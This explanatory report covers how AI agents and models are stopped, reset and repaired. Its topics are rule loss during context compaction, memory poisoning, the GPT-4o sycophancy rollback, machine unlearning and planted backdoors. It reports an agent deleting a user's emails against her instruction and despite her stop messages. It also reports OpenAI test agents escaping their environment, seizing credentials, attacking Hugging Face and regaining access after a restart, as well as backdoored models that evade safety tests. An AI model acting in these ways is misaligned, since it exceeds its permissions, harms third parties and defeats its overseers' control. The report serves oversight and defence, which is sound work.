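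Agents can also remain able to complete a task over a long session. Salle and colleagues had agents replicate research papers, rebuild programs and train small models, and varied how early compaction took place. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no relationship to the number of compactions. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored about 0.60 on the paper test with late compaction but 0.38 with early compaction, which forced it to summarise more often. The researchers used only a few tasks from each benchmark and ran each set-up twice per task, so they could have missed small losses.

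### Harmful entries in saved memory

Starting a new conversation does not help if the fault is in a saved memory, because the software can insert the same entry again. Someone can plant a faulty entry by hiding an instruction in material that an agent processes, a technique called *memory poisoning*. Careless summarising can also produce one. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a supplier's document describes a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the date and, in July, pays an invoice to an obsolete account.

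Their benchmark contains 310 cases from programming, science, office work and daily life. In each case, the agent first meets the harmful content during an ordinary task. If the content enters its memory, the researchers make two copies of that memory. They give the agent with the first copy a later task that looks harmless, to test whether the entry causes damage. They ask the agent with the second copy to repair its memory, in neutral terms that don't name the bad entry. The researchers ran every case on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model.

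On average, the harmful entry persisted in 84.2 per cent of cases, and in 50.3 per cent of all cases it went on to cause the specified harm. Repair had these results:

| Harmful entry | Useful memories | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gone | All kept | 56.1% |
| Gone | Some lost | 30.2% |
| Still there | All kept | 6.4% |
| Still there | Some lost | 7.3% |

The success rate would be 86.3 per cent if only deletions counted, but in more than a third of those successes the agent also lost something it needed. Spirit's engineers faced a milder version of this problem and transmitted the most valuable data before the wipe.

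The success of repair could depend heavily on the software around the memory system. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, repair succeeded in 93.3 per cent of poisoned cases on the agent OpenClaw but in only 24.0 per cent on another agent, Hermes. Operators therefore have to test repair on the complete system. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per combination and used an AI model to judge most of the outcomes. Its judgments matched those of human annotators about 91 per cent of the time, so differences of a few points mean little, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 69 points.

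A survey by Ding and colleagues, published a month earlier, had found no work that reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it took. The share of works with any form of rollback had risen from zero before 2025 to 9.5 per cent in 2026.

The harmful entry is hard to find because it may look harmless until something activates it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that the agent may also have rewritten the entry in its own words, so that it reads like any other note. The paper therefore bases an entry's authority on where it came from, which rewording doesn't change.

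Munirathinam likewise found that recording each entry's source helped most in recovering a poisoned memory. Munirathinam developed both the test and the memory format that records the sources, so an independent trial would be useful. The finding is plausible, though, because a record of sources can help identify poisoned entries even when their wording looks normal.

Even when the bad entry has been correctly identified, items derived from it remain. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, lists what a rollback should cover besides the original memory: summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, learned skills, permissions, cached plans, shared files and outputs that have left the system. It measures completeness only against the derived items that have been found, so a rollback can score 100 per cent and still miss others.

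### The agent that deleted emails without asking

Losing memory can be as dangerous as keeping it, because the lost text may include an instruction that limits what the agent does. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, described such a case on X. She ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home and had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

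Yue used her phone to try to stop the agent. Simon Willison's weblog describes her screenshots, which show the messages "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The commands continued until she ran to the Mac mini and killed all the agent's processes.

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the word "stop". If they were right, her longer messages may have reached the model only as more text to interpret. A red button on a factory robot does not depend on wording. Killing the processes worked because, like cutting the power, it did not need the agent's cooperation. Her messages failed the third of the six conditions for a reset that removes the danger, because the order did not reach the part that was running.

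Accounts of the damage differ. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces a reply in which the agent said it had trashed or archived "hundreds" of emails. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the whole inbox was gone, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. All of these accounts depend on Yue's posts, and nobody has published an independent examination of the machine.

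Yue's explanation is likely but not certain. Before the incident, she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she told another user that she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent later replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it, but this proves little because Yue had just restated the rule in her question.

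Wang, Zhang and colleagues re-created the situation with a different model in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They gave an agent an inbox and told it not to act until instructed, compacted its context once it exceeded 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

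The rule survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries had lost the rule (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries had kept it (8 per cent). This supports Yue's explanation, although it can't show what happened on her computer. Restating the rule in the first message after compaction helped, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

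### Why summaries lose rules

The prompt used to produce a summary often includes an instruction to keep the user's rules. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It calls for a concise summary that helps another model continue the work and includes "important context, constraints, or user preferences". Salle and colleagues suspect that summaries omit rules about what not to do because a model can continue the work without them.

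Researchers tracked whether three rules against cheating in a programming test remained in the summaries produced when AI agents' context was compacted. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that is omitted rarely returns. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. But the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they started.

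Estimates of how many rules survive summarisation vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into contexts of about 100,000 tokens, many of them pieced together from unrelated conversations, and found that summaries kept 17 per cent of the rules. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that 81 per cent survived the next summary. The second figure is probably closer to what a programmer experiences with a good model, but losses differed greatly by type of instruction. The sessions lost 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, compared with 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its own files what it was asked to build, but not what it was told to leave alone.

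*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models break a rule more often after the conversation containing it is compacted into a summary. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long series of ordinary tasks and then a request that would break the rule. None broke it while the full conversation was available. After one compaction, the violation rate rose to 30 per cent on average and 59 per cent for the worst models. The rate was 38 per cent when the summary omitted the rule and zero when the summary kept it. In a separate check, one model followed the rule throughout a long conversation, broke it in 60 per cent of trials when the summary omitted it, and obeyed again when the experimenter put it back. This suggests that the missing rule, rather than the length of the conversation, caused the violations.

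Compaction raised violations of company rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6. Training has made models somewhat reluctant to break general norms, and compaction can't remove that reluctance because it is in the weights. A rule to ask Summer Yue before acting exists only in text, which compaction can remove.

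### Keeping safety instructions out of erasable memory

How often agents break a rule after compaction depends heavily on where the operator puts it. Violations did not increase when Chen placed the rule in a system message that compaction leaves unchanged. They rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, by 45 when it was a saved memory and by 33 when it came from a tool. For rules that arrive during a conversation, the software can keep a separate copy and add it to the context again after each compaction. In Chen's main test, this brought violations back to zero and used about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents still completed 99 per cent of permitted actions.

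Wang and colleagues automated the collection of rules with a small language model, which reads each user message and adds any rule it finds to a list. The software then appends the list to the summary. The list contained 90 to 95 per cent of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, agents chose the permitted one about 54 per cent of the time with the summary alone, which is close to chance, and 93 to 96 per cent of the time when the list was added.

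A protected copy can still fail because the model may follow conflicting text instead. In Chen's tests, a message falsely attributed to the operator raised violations from zero to 17 per cent, and labelling the rule as the operator's own only reduced this to 10 per cent. Restraints on actions that can't easily be undone should be enforced outside the text the model reads. If Yue's agent had had read-only access to her mail, it could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

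After the incident, Yue's agent saved the rule in a file called MEMORY.md, which compaction does not alter. That fixes the fault she described, but the agent can still edit the file, and a user who wipes the agent's memory to remove a poisoned entry would erase the rule as well. An operator should therefore keep safety instructions in a separate place that neither the agent nor an ordinary memory wipe can change, and check that they are in force before the agent resumes work.

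An operator who keeps dated copies of an agent's memory can restore an earlier copy instead of starting again from an empty memory. The release notes for OpenClaw's October version, *v2026.10.1* (2026), list full backups among the new features. Restoring a backup made before the harmful entry discards every useful memory saved after that backup, and it may bring back entries that the user had deliberately deleted. If each entry carries its date and source, the operator can then add back the later entries that came from trusted sources. A person would probably still need to read any entry that combines trusted and untrusted material.

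Some designs have a person review what enters the memory. In Munirathinam's format, an operator can require approval for new entries, which the agent cannot see until a reviewer accepts them. An optional feature approves entries automatically once the reviewer has made the same decision often enough. This saves work, but a harmful entry that resembles earlier harmless ones could get through unread.

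When a complete wipe is needed, the agent should have no part in it. *MutMem* (2026), a memory system for agents, keeps its wipe function offline and out of the agent's list of tools. A person with verified authority has to type an exact confirmation. The program then blocks new connections to the database, ends the existing ones, deletes everything and signs a receipt that gives the number of deleted items but not their contents. Because the connections close first, an agent that is still running can't write a harmful entry back into the database during the wipe.

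## Undoing what a model has learned

Completely wiping an agent's saved memory leaves the model's weights unchanged. A restart loads the same weights, so behavior learned in training is present from the first reply.

An operator can try to remove such a habit in three ways. It can roll back to an earlier version of the model that lacks the habit. It can retrain the model from the beginning without whatever caused the problem, which means paying for the whole training again. Or it can try unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights. Rollback is by far the fastest, and OpenAI used it in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, flatter its users.

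### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such an update. Engineers first train a base model on examples of good replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The weight engineers give each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

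The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how a shift in the weights given to different training signals can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users give the honest reply 4 and the flattering one 9. If user feedback counts for a fifth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If it counts for half, the same scores put the flattering reply ahead by 7 to 6, and training will encourage flattery from then on.

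Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o's sycophancy included validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, as well as complimenting them.

OpenAI's automated tests had generally produced good results before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch. The company launched the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

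The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI's measurements in such trials include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to collect approval would do well in both training and the trial, a problem that resembles a common-cause failure.

The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April and reached all of them by Friday. OpenAI monitored it over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system message, which reduced the problem without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter report OpenAI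 published that Tuesday.

Changing the instructions was a sensible stopgap, since text can be replaced much faster than a model that large. It could not fully fix the problem, because the training still favoured flattery and the instructions only countered that tendency.

OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Most of these measures help people notice a fault sooner. The changes are based on OpenAI's own account of what went wrong, which it called an early assessment.

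### What a rollback gives up

A rollback needs a saved version that is known to be good, and OpenAI's evidence that the older version of GPT-4o was good came mostly from experience. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it could not have certified that the older version was free of it. It had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and it described the restored version only as "more balanced". The rollback was a large improvement, but it returned users to a familiar level of sycophancy and did not eliminate it.

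The restored version also lacked the update's improvements, including fresher data. To get them back, OpenAI had to train another update without the flattery. The company suspects the flattery came from a combination of changes that were harmless separately, which would make retraining without it harder than removing a single bad change.

Restoring an earlier version cannot remove a fault that was already in the base model, because every saved version has it. Developers also cannot recall a faulty model once anyone can download its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, which says that nobody can roll back all the existing copies of such a model. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it.

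### A definition of forgetting

Retraining from the beginning is the most convincing way to remove something from a model, so researchers use it as the standard for unlearning. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, were concerned with privacy law, which can give people the right to have their data erased. Their definition of what is now called *exact unlearning* can be written as

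P(train on D′, then unlearn d<sub>u</sub>) = P(train on D)

Here d<sub>u</sub> is the data a user u wants removed, D is everybody else's data, and D′ is the two together. P is the probability distribution of the models a procedure can produce. The two sides must be identical and use the same training method.

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. The weights start at random values and the data arrive in random order, so two runs on the same data give two different models. Suppose that training without the user's record would produce a model of type A in 70 per cent of runs and type B in the other 30. An exact unlearning procedure must then produce A and B in the same proportions. A procedure that always produced A would fail the definition, even though each model it produced could have come from training without the record.

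Two models can have the same weights even though they learned from different data, so nobody can confirm exact unlearning by inspecting one finished model. The proof has to come from the procedure. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore rely on a training method that guarantees exact unlearning if the company follows it correctly.

A company cannot directly subtract the record's influence from a large neural network. Each step of training starts from the weights that all earlier steps produced, so a record used on the first day slightly alters every later adjustment, and no efficient method exists for measuring the total effect. The company could return to the weights it saved just before it used the record, but that is a rollback and loses everything the model learned later. *Differential privacy*, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect a model, doesn't satisfy the definition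 either. The limit is always above zero, because a model that no record could affect would learn nothing.

### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing the data in advance into equal parts, called shards, and training a separate model on each.

For example, a company can split a million records into ten shards of 100,000 and train a separate model on each, with no exchange between the models during training. When someone asks the system a question, all ten models answer and the system returns the majority answer. If a user then withdraws a record from shard 4, the company discards model 4 and trains a new one on the remaining 99,999 records, which takes about a tenth of the work of retraining everything. This also meets the definition exactly, because the other nine models were never trained on the record.

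The company can reduce retraining further by cutting each shard into slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and the company saves the weights before adding each slice. To remove a record, it retrains from the last save made before that record was added. With ten slices and the same number of passes at every stage, the stages take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of work, for a total of 55. Removing a record takes from 10 units, if it is in the last slice, to 55, if it is in the first. Averaged across the slices, the saving is 30 per cent.

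The benefit shrinks as requests accumulate. If ten people withdraw their records at once, those records will be in about 6.5 of the ten shards on average:

10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5

With thirty requests the figure is 9.6, so the company would save little time compared with retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stopped saving time at about three requests per shard.

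Accuracy can also fall, because each model is trained on less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the researchers retrained 4.63 times as fast as from scratch on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures reduced the loss to about 2 points, but a company that does this can't remove anything the earlier model had learned.

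Researchers still use the method for small systems. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies it to image classifiers that must forget a whole category of pictures. The data must then be split deliberately, since a random split would put pictures of that category in every shard.

This difficulty is worse for large language models, because an unwanted ability, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, can come from thousands of documents scattered through the training data. Ten small language models taking a vote would also be a weak substitute for one large model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) note in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the scale of large language models makes exact unlearning impractical, and most research on these models has pursued approximate unlearning instead.

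### Approximate unlearning and its main test

*Approximate unlearning* starts from the finished model and adjusts it with a small amount of extra training. Researchers prepare a *forget set*, with examples of what the model should lose, and a *retain set*, with examples of what it should keep. One simple method minimises

L = −L<sub>forget</sub> + L<sub>retain</sub>

where each L on the right measures how badly the model predicts the text in that set. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse on the forget set while keeping it good on the retain set. Another method, RMU, leaves the outputs alone and pushes the model's internal signals in a random direction whenever it processes text of the unwanted kind.

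A model that has been made to forget a subject usually fails questions about it, but it may have lost the knowledge or only stopped using it. To find out which, researchers briefly train the model on the forgotten material. If it learns the material much faster than a model without that knowledge could, the knowledge was still in the weights. This *relearning* test matters even when nobody is trying to restore the knowledge, because companies routinely train models further for other purposes, and that training could also bring it back.

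A little further training can undo many unlearning methods. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 evaluation in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had removed. According to the survey, NPO, another common method, is weak because it leaves the weights at a point where even a small change undoes the unlearning, and any further training changes the weights.

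Lee and colleagues showed that a model can retain knowledge even when its outputs suggest that the knowledge is gone. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs on both languages, so the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when both models were trained on Korean text for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned the language much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained only to imitate the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

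All three models behaved alike before the retraining, so the difference must have been in their starting weights. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in models that were supposed to forget multiplication and division. An operator who checks only a model's answers after unlearning could therefore miss knowledge that remains in its weights.

Results for the newest methods are mixed. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored best of eight on a standard set of invented facts, as judged by an AI model, but it did worse after the model trained on those facts again. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how each training step adjusts the weights. With one variant, the model stayed close to one that had never seen the forgotten data, even after retraining on a tenth of that data. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a model that handles both images and text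 answered 29.3 per cent of questions about forgotten pictures correctly, and only 30.6 per cent after retraining on a fifth of them. The last two results are encouraging, but both tests retrained the models on only a small part of what they had forgotten, and the methods could still fail a test with more retraining.

### Removal that lasts

The third model in the Korean experiment suggests a more durable method. In *distillation*, a new model learns by imitating the outputs of another. Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then distilled it into a new model with random weights. The new model learned the behavior the old one still showed, but mostly did not pick up the abilities that unlearning had only suppressed. In some tests it relearned the forgotten material nearly as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it.

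This amounts to training a new model, so the researchers looked for a cheaper version. They damaged the old weights instead of discarding them:

θ<sub>new</sub> = (1 − α) × θ<sub>old</sub> + α × β × N

θ<sub>old</sub> stands for the weights after unlearning and N for random numbers of the kind used to start a new model, while β sets the strength of that noise. The important setting is α, which runs from 0, where the old weights stay as they are, to 1, where nothing remains of them. Distillation then repairs the damaged model. A higher α makes the removal more durable and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It also required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires somebody or something to judge all of it.

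Those results come from small models built for the experiment. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model made by Google, the method slowed the return of hazardous knowledge but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by about 5 per cent. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little data, only 0.015 per cent of the amount used in its original training. A developer with the full data might do better, but that is still conjecture.

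The other durable approach is to keep the material out of the training data from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, after filtering out documents on biology that could be misused. They used a list of keywords to find suspect documents, and in one version a small language model then checked some of them. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects. They resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid one of the best safeguards added after training.

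*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of making a small model trained on English Wikipedia ignorant of biology. The study measured how much biology text it took to bring the model back to the level of an ordinary one.

| How the researchers removed biology | Text needed to restore it (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 |
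| Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 |
| Confining biology to a removable part of the model | 92 |

The method in the last row prepares a model for a later memory wipe by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, in this case biology. When the model trains on a biology article, only the weights in that part can change. When it trains on other articles, that part is switched off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. The wipe, done after training, sets the reserved weights to zero. Biology articles that nobody has labelled still tend to alter mainly the reserved part, so the method tolerates labelling mistakes better than a filter does. It slowed general learning by 6 per cent.

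Filtering may work better as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*) removed single words and phrases about medicine from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models across the range they tested, but their largest model is still far smaller than commercial ones.

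Filtering training data doesn't help with a model that has already been trained. A company that discovers an unwanted ability after training has to choose between training a new model, which is expensive, and applying a cheap fix that may not last. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. An agent with a search engine could look it up, so limiting what agents can retrieve may matter as much as limiting what is in their weights.

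### Habits and planted behaviours

Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for habits. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke. They suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can catch, while a general tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. GPT-4o's flattery fits this hypothesis. OpenAI traced the flattery to the way it rewarded replies, which filtering the training documents would not have changed.

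The most cited evidence that learned behaviour can survive attempts to correct it is a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a certain cue, then put them through the usual kinds of safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the planted behaviour could survive every kind. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the cue more exactly, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real cue appeared. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes only that later training is not a dependable way to remove planted behaviour. The experiment did not show that models develop such behaviour by themselves, or how common planted behaviour is.

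Later work suggests that planted behaviour does not generally persist. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that ordinary further training substantially eroded it in programming agents, though how much survived depended on the model. An operator can't rely on that erosion, because a test without the right cue gives the same result whether the behaviour is gone or dormant.

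Restoring a version saved before the behaviour was planted avoids the problem, because nobody needs to know the cue. But many companies build on weights they got from somebody else. If the behaviour was already in those weights, all of the company's own saved versions contain it, and the company has to start again from a different model.

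## Stopping runaway agents at OpenAI in 2026

A company has to stop the running copies of a model before it can repair or replace the model. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents left the environment they were allowed to work in and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack nine days after it began.

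OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for these tests to measure the most its models could do. It also ran many agents at once. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*.

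### The restart of 7 July

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. It missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, according to the technical report that OpenAI released in August, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

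On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service that supplied them with software. Responders found the next day that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The responders took the service offline, preserved its stored data, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version without the known weakness. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again by a different route.

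The restart did not meet the sixth condition for a reset that removes the danger, because OpenAI had not dealt with the cause. It had closed one opening, but the agents still had reasons to look for others. OpenAI later blamed a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also reports that the agents that found a new way to exchange messages on 8 July ran on a model trained while the earlier message exchange was active. If the model learned the habit during that training, the habit was in its weights, which rebuilding a server does not change.

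### Eight days before the first stop

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
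| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and blocks new launches of the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work with the main model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had overlooked |

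The delay from the first intrusion to the first stop was:

8 days 7 h 25 min (until the alert) + 5 h 34 min (until the first stop) = 8 days 12 h 59 min

The delay was about 205 hours, and 97 per cent of it passed before the alert. A command that ends a program usually takes effect within seconds, and even a minute would be less than a ten-thousandth of the delay, so a faster command would have made no practical difference. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days when the first order came.

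Hugging Face had noticed the attack first but, as The Record reported, did not know who was responsible. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when its investigators came across Hugging Face credentials, asked the company to revoke them, and learned that it had already done so.

The last five and a half hours also mattered. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and the timing may have slowed the response. By the time responders began stopping the tests, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent that can tamper with the monitoring might disable both the alarm and any stop that depends on it, a common-cause failure.

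A British case shows that a faster response is possible. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) detected unusual data transfers from its own research systems. In 10 of 122 runs of one test, agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI reports that it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. The comparable figure for OpenAI is the five and a half hours after the alert, not the full 205 hours, and AISI had only one test to stop.

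### Everything that has to stop

An agent's model may run on one group of computers and the software that carries out its actions on another, while the agent has accounts on several more. On 20 August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on such systems, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes as interim, with formal guidance to follow. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" at any time. The NCSC warns that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that operators also need ways to cut its network access and its connection to the model.

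OpenAI's response in July shows how much more there can be to stop.

| What has to stop | What can happen otherwise | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | The agents continue to act | Stopped the tests and ended six groups of programs that agents had created |
| Queued jobs | New agents start after the old ones have stopped | Blocked the test from launching |
| Credentials | Another agent uses them to get back in | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
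| Network routes | Agents reach outside systems or one another | Cut outbound connections and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages |
| The service that runs the model | Any surviving agent software can ask it for the next step | Shut down the model family and locked away its weights |
| Instructions that other systems have accepted | Those systems carry them out without the agent | Began removing files from an outside platform and rebuilding affected servers |

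Cutting an agent's connection to its model is probably the best first move, because the agent can't choose a new action without the model. But any program the agent has already started will keep running. If an agent schedules a bank transfer for Friday and the operator shuts the agent down on Thursday, the bank will still send the money unless somebody cancels the transfer with the bank.

In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent replaced trusted software in a store that other computers load their programs from at startup. A hard reset is usually a harmless first step, but resetting one of those computers could have run the agent's version automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

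On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code left in storage from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the first agents could not have prevented this, because the keys and code remained on a server. Somebody had to find and erase them, and replace the keys.

OpenAI shut down the overlooked version of the model on 29 July, more than nine days after responders had stopped the first tests. That version received little traffic, and OpenAI does not link it to the attack, but a company can't be sure it has stopped a model unless it knows where every copy is running. OpenAI is now developing a tool that finds and halts tests by the type of work, agent or task.

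Some of the NCSC's other advice would make this search easier. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire as soon as practicable. Many of OpenAI's agents had shared a single credential, so revoking it would have affected all of them, and in July some obtained access tokens valid for a year. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people can watch. It had earlier told organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, as covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Companies can also buy a stop function, such as the "Agentic Kill Switch" from the security firm Straiker, but its usefulness depends on how many of the six items in the table it reaches.

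### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a rule for severe alerts. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

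The rule makes pausing the default. On 27 June the staff on call confirmed that the activity was real but let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they could have let it continue only if they had proved the alert false. On 19 July the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before agents began reading the stored secrets.

Such a rule causes some unnecessary pauses. As an invented example, suppose a company receives 100 severe alerts a year and two are real. An unnecessary pause costs $10,000 in idle computers, and a runaway agent does $200,000 of damage an hour. Staff can dismiss 88 of the 98 false alarms within half an hour, but need five and a half hours to be certain about the other ten and the two real alerts.

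| Policy | Cost of unnecessary pauses | Damage before the stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at every alert | $980,000 | $0 | $980,000 |
| Pause after 30 minutes unless staff have ruled out danger | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Pause only when staff are certain | $0 | $2,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

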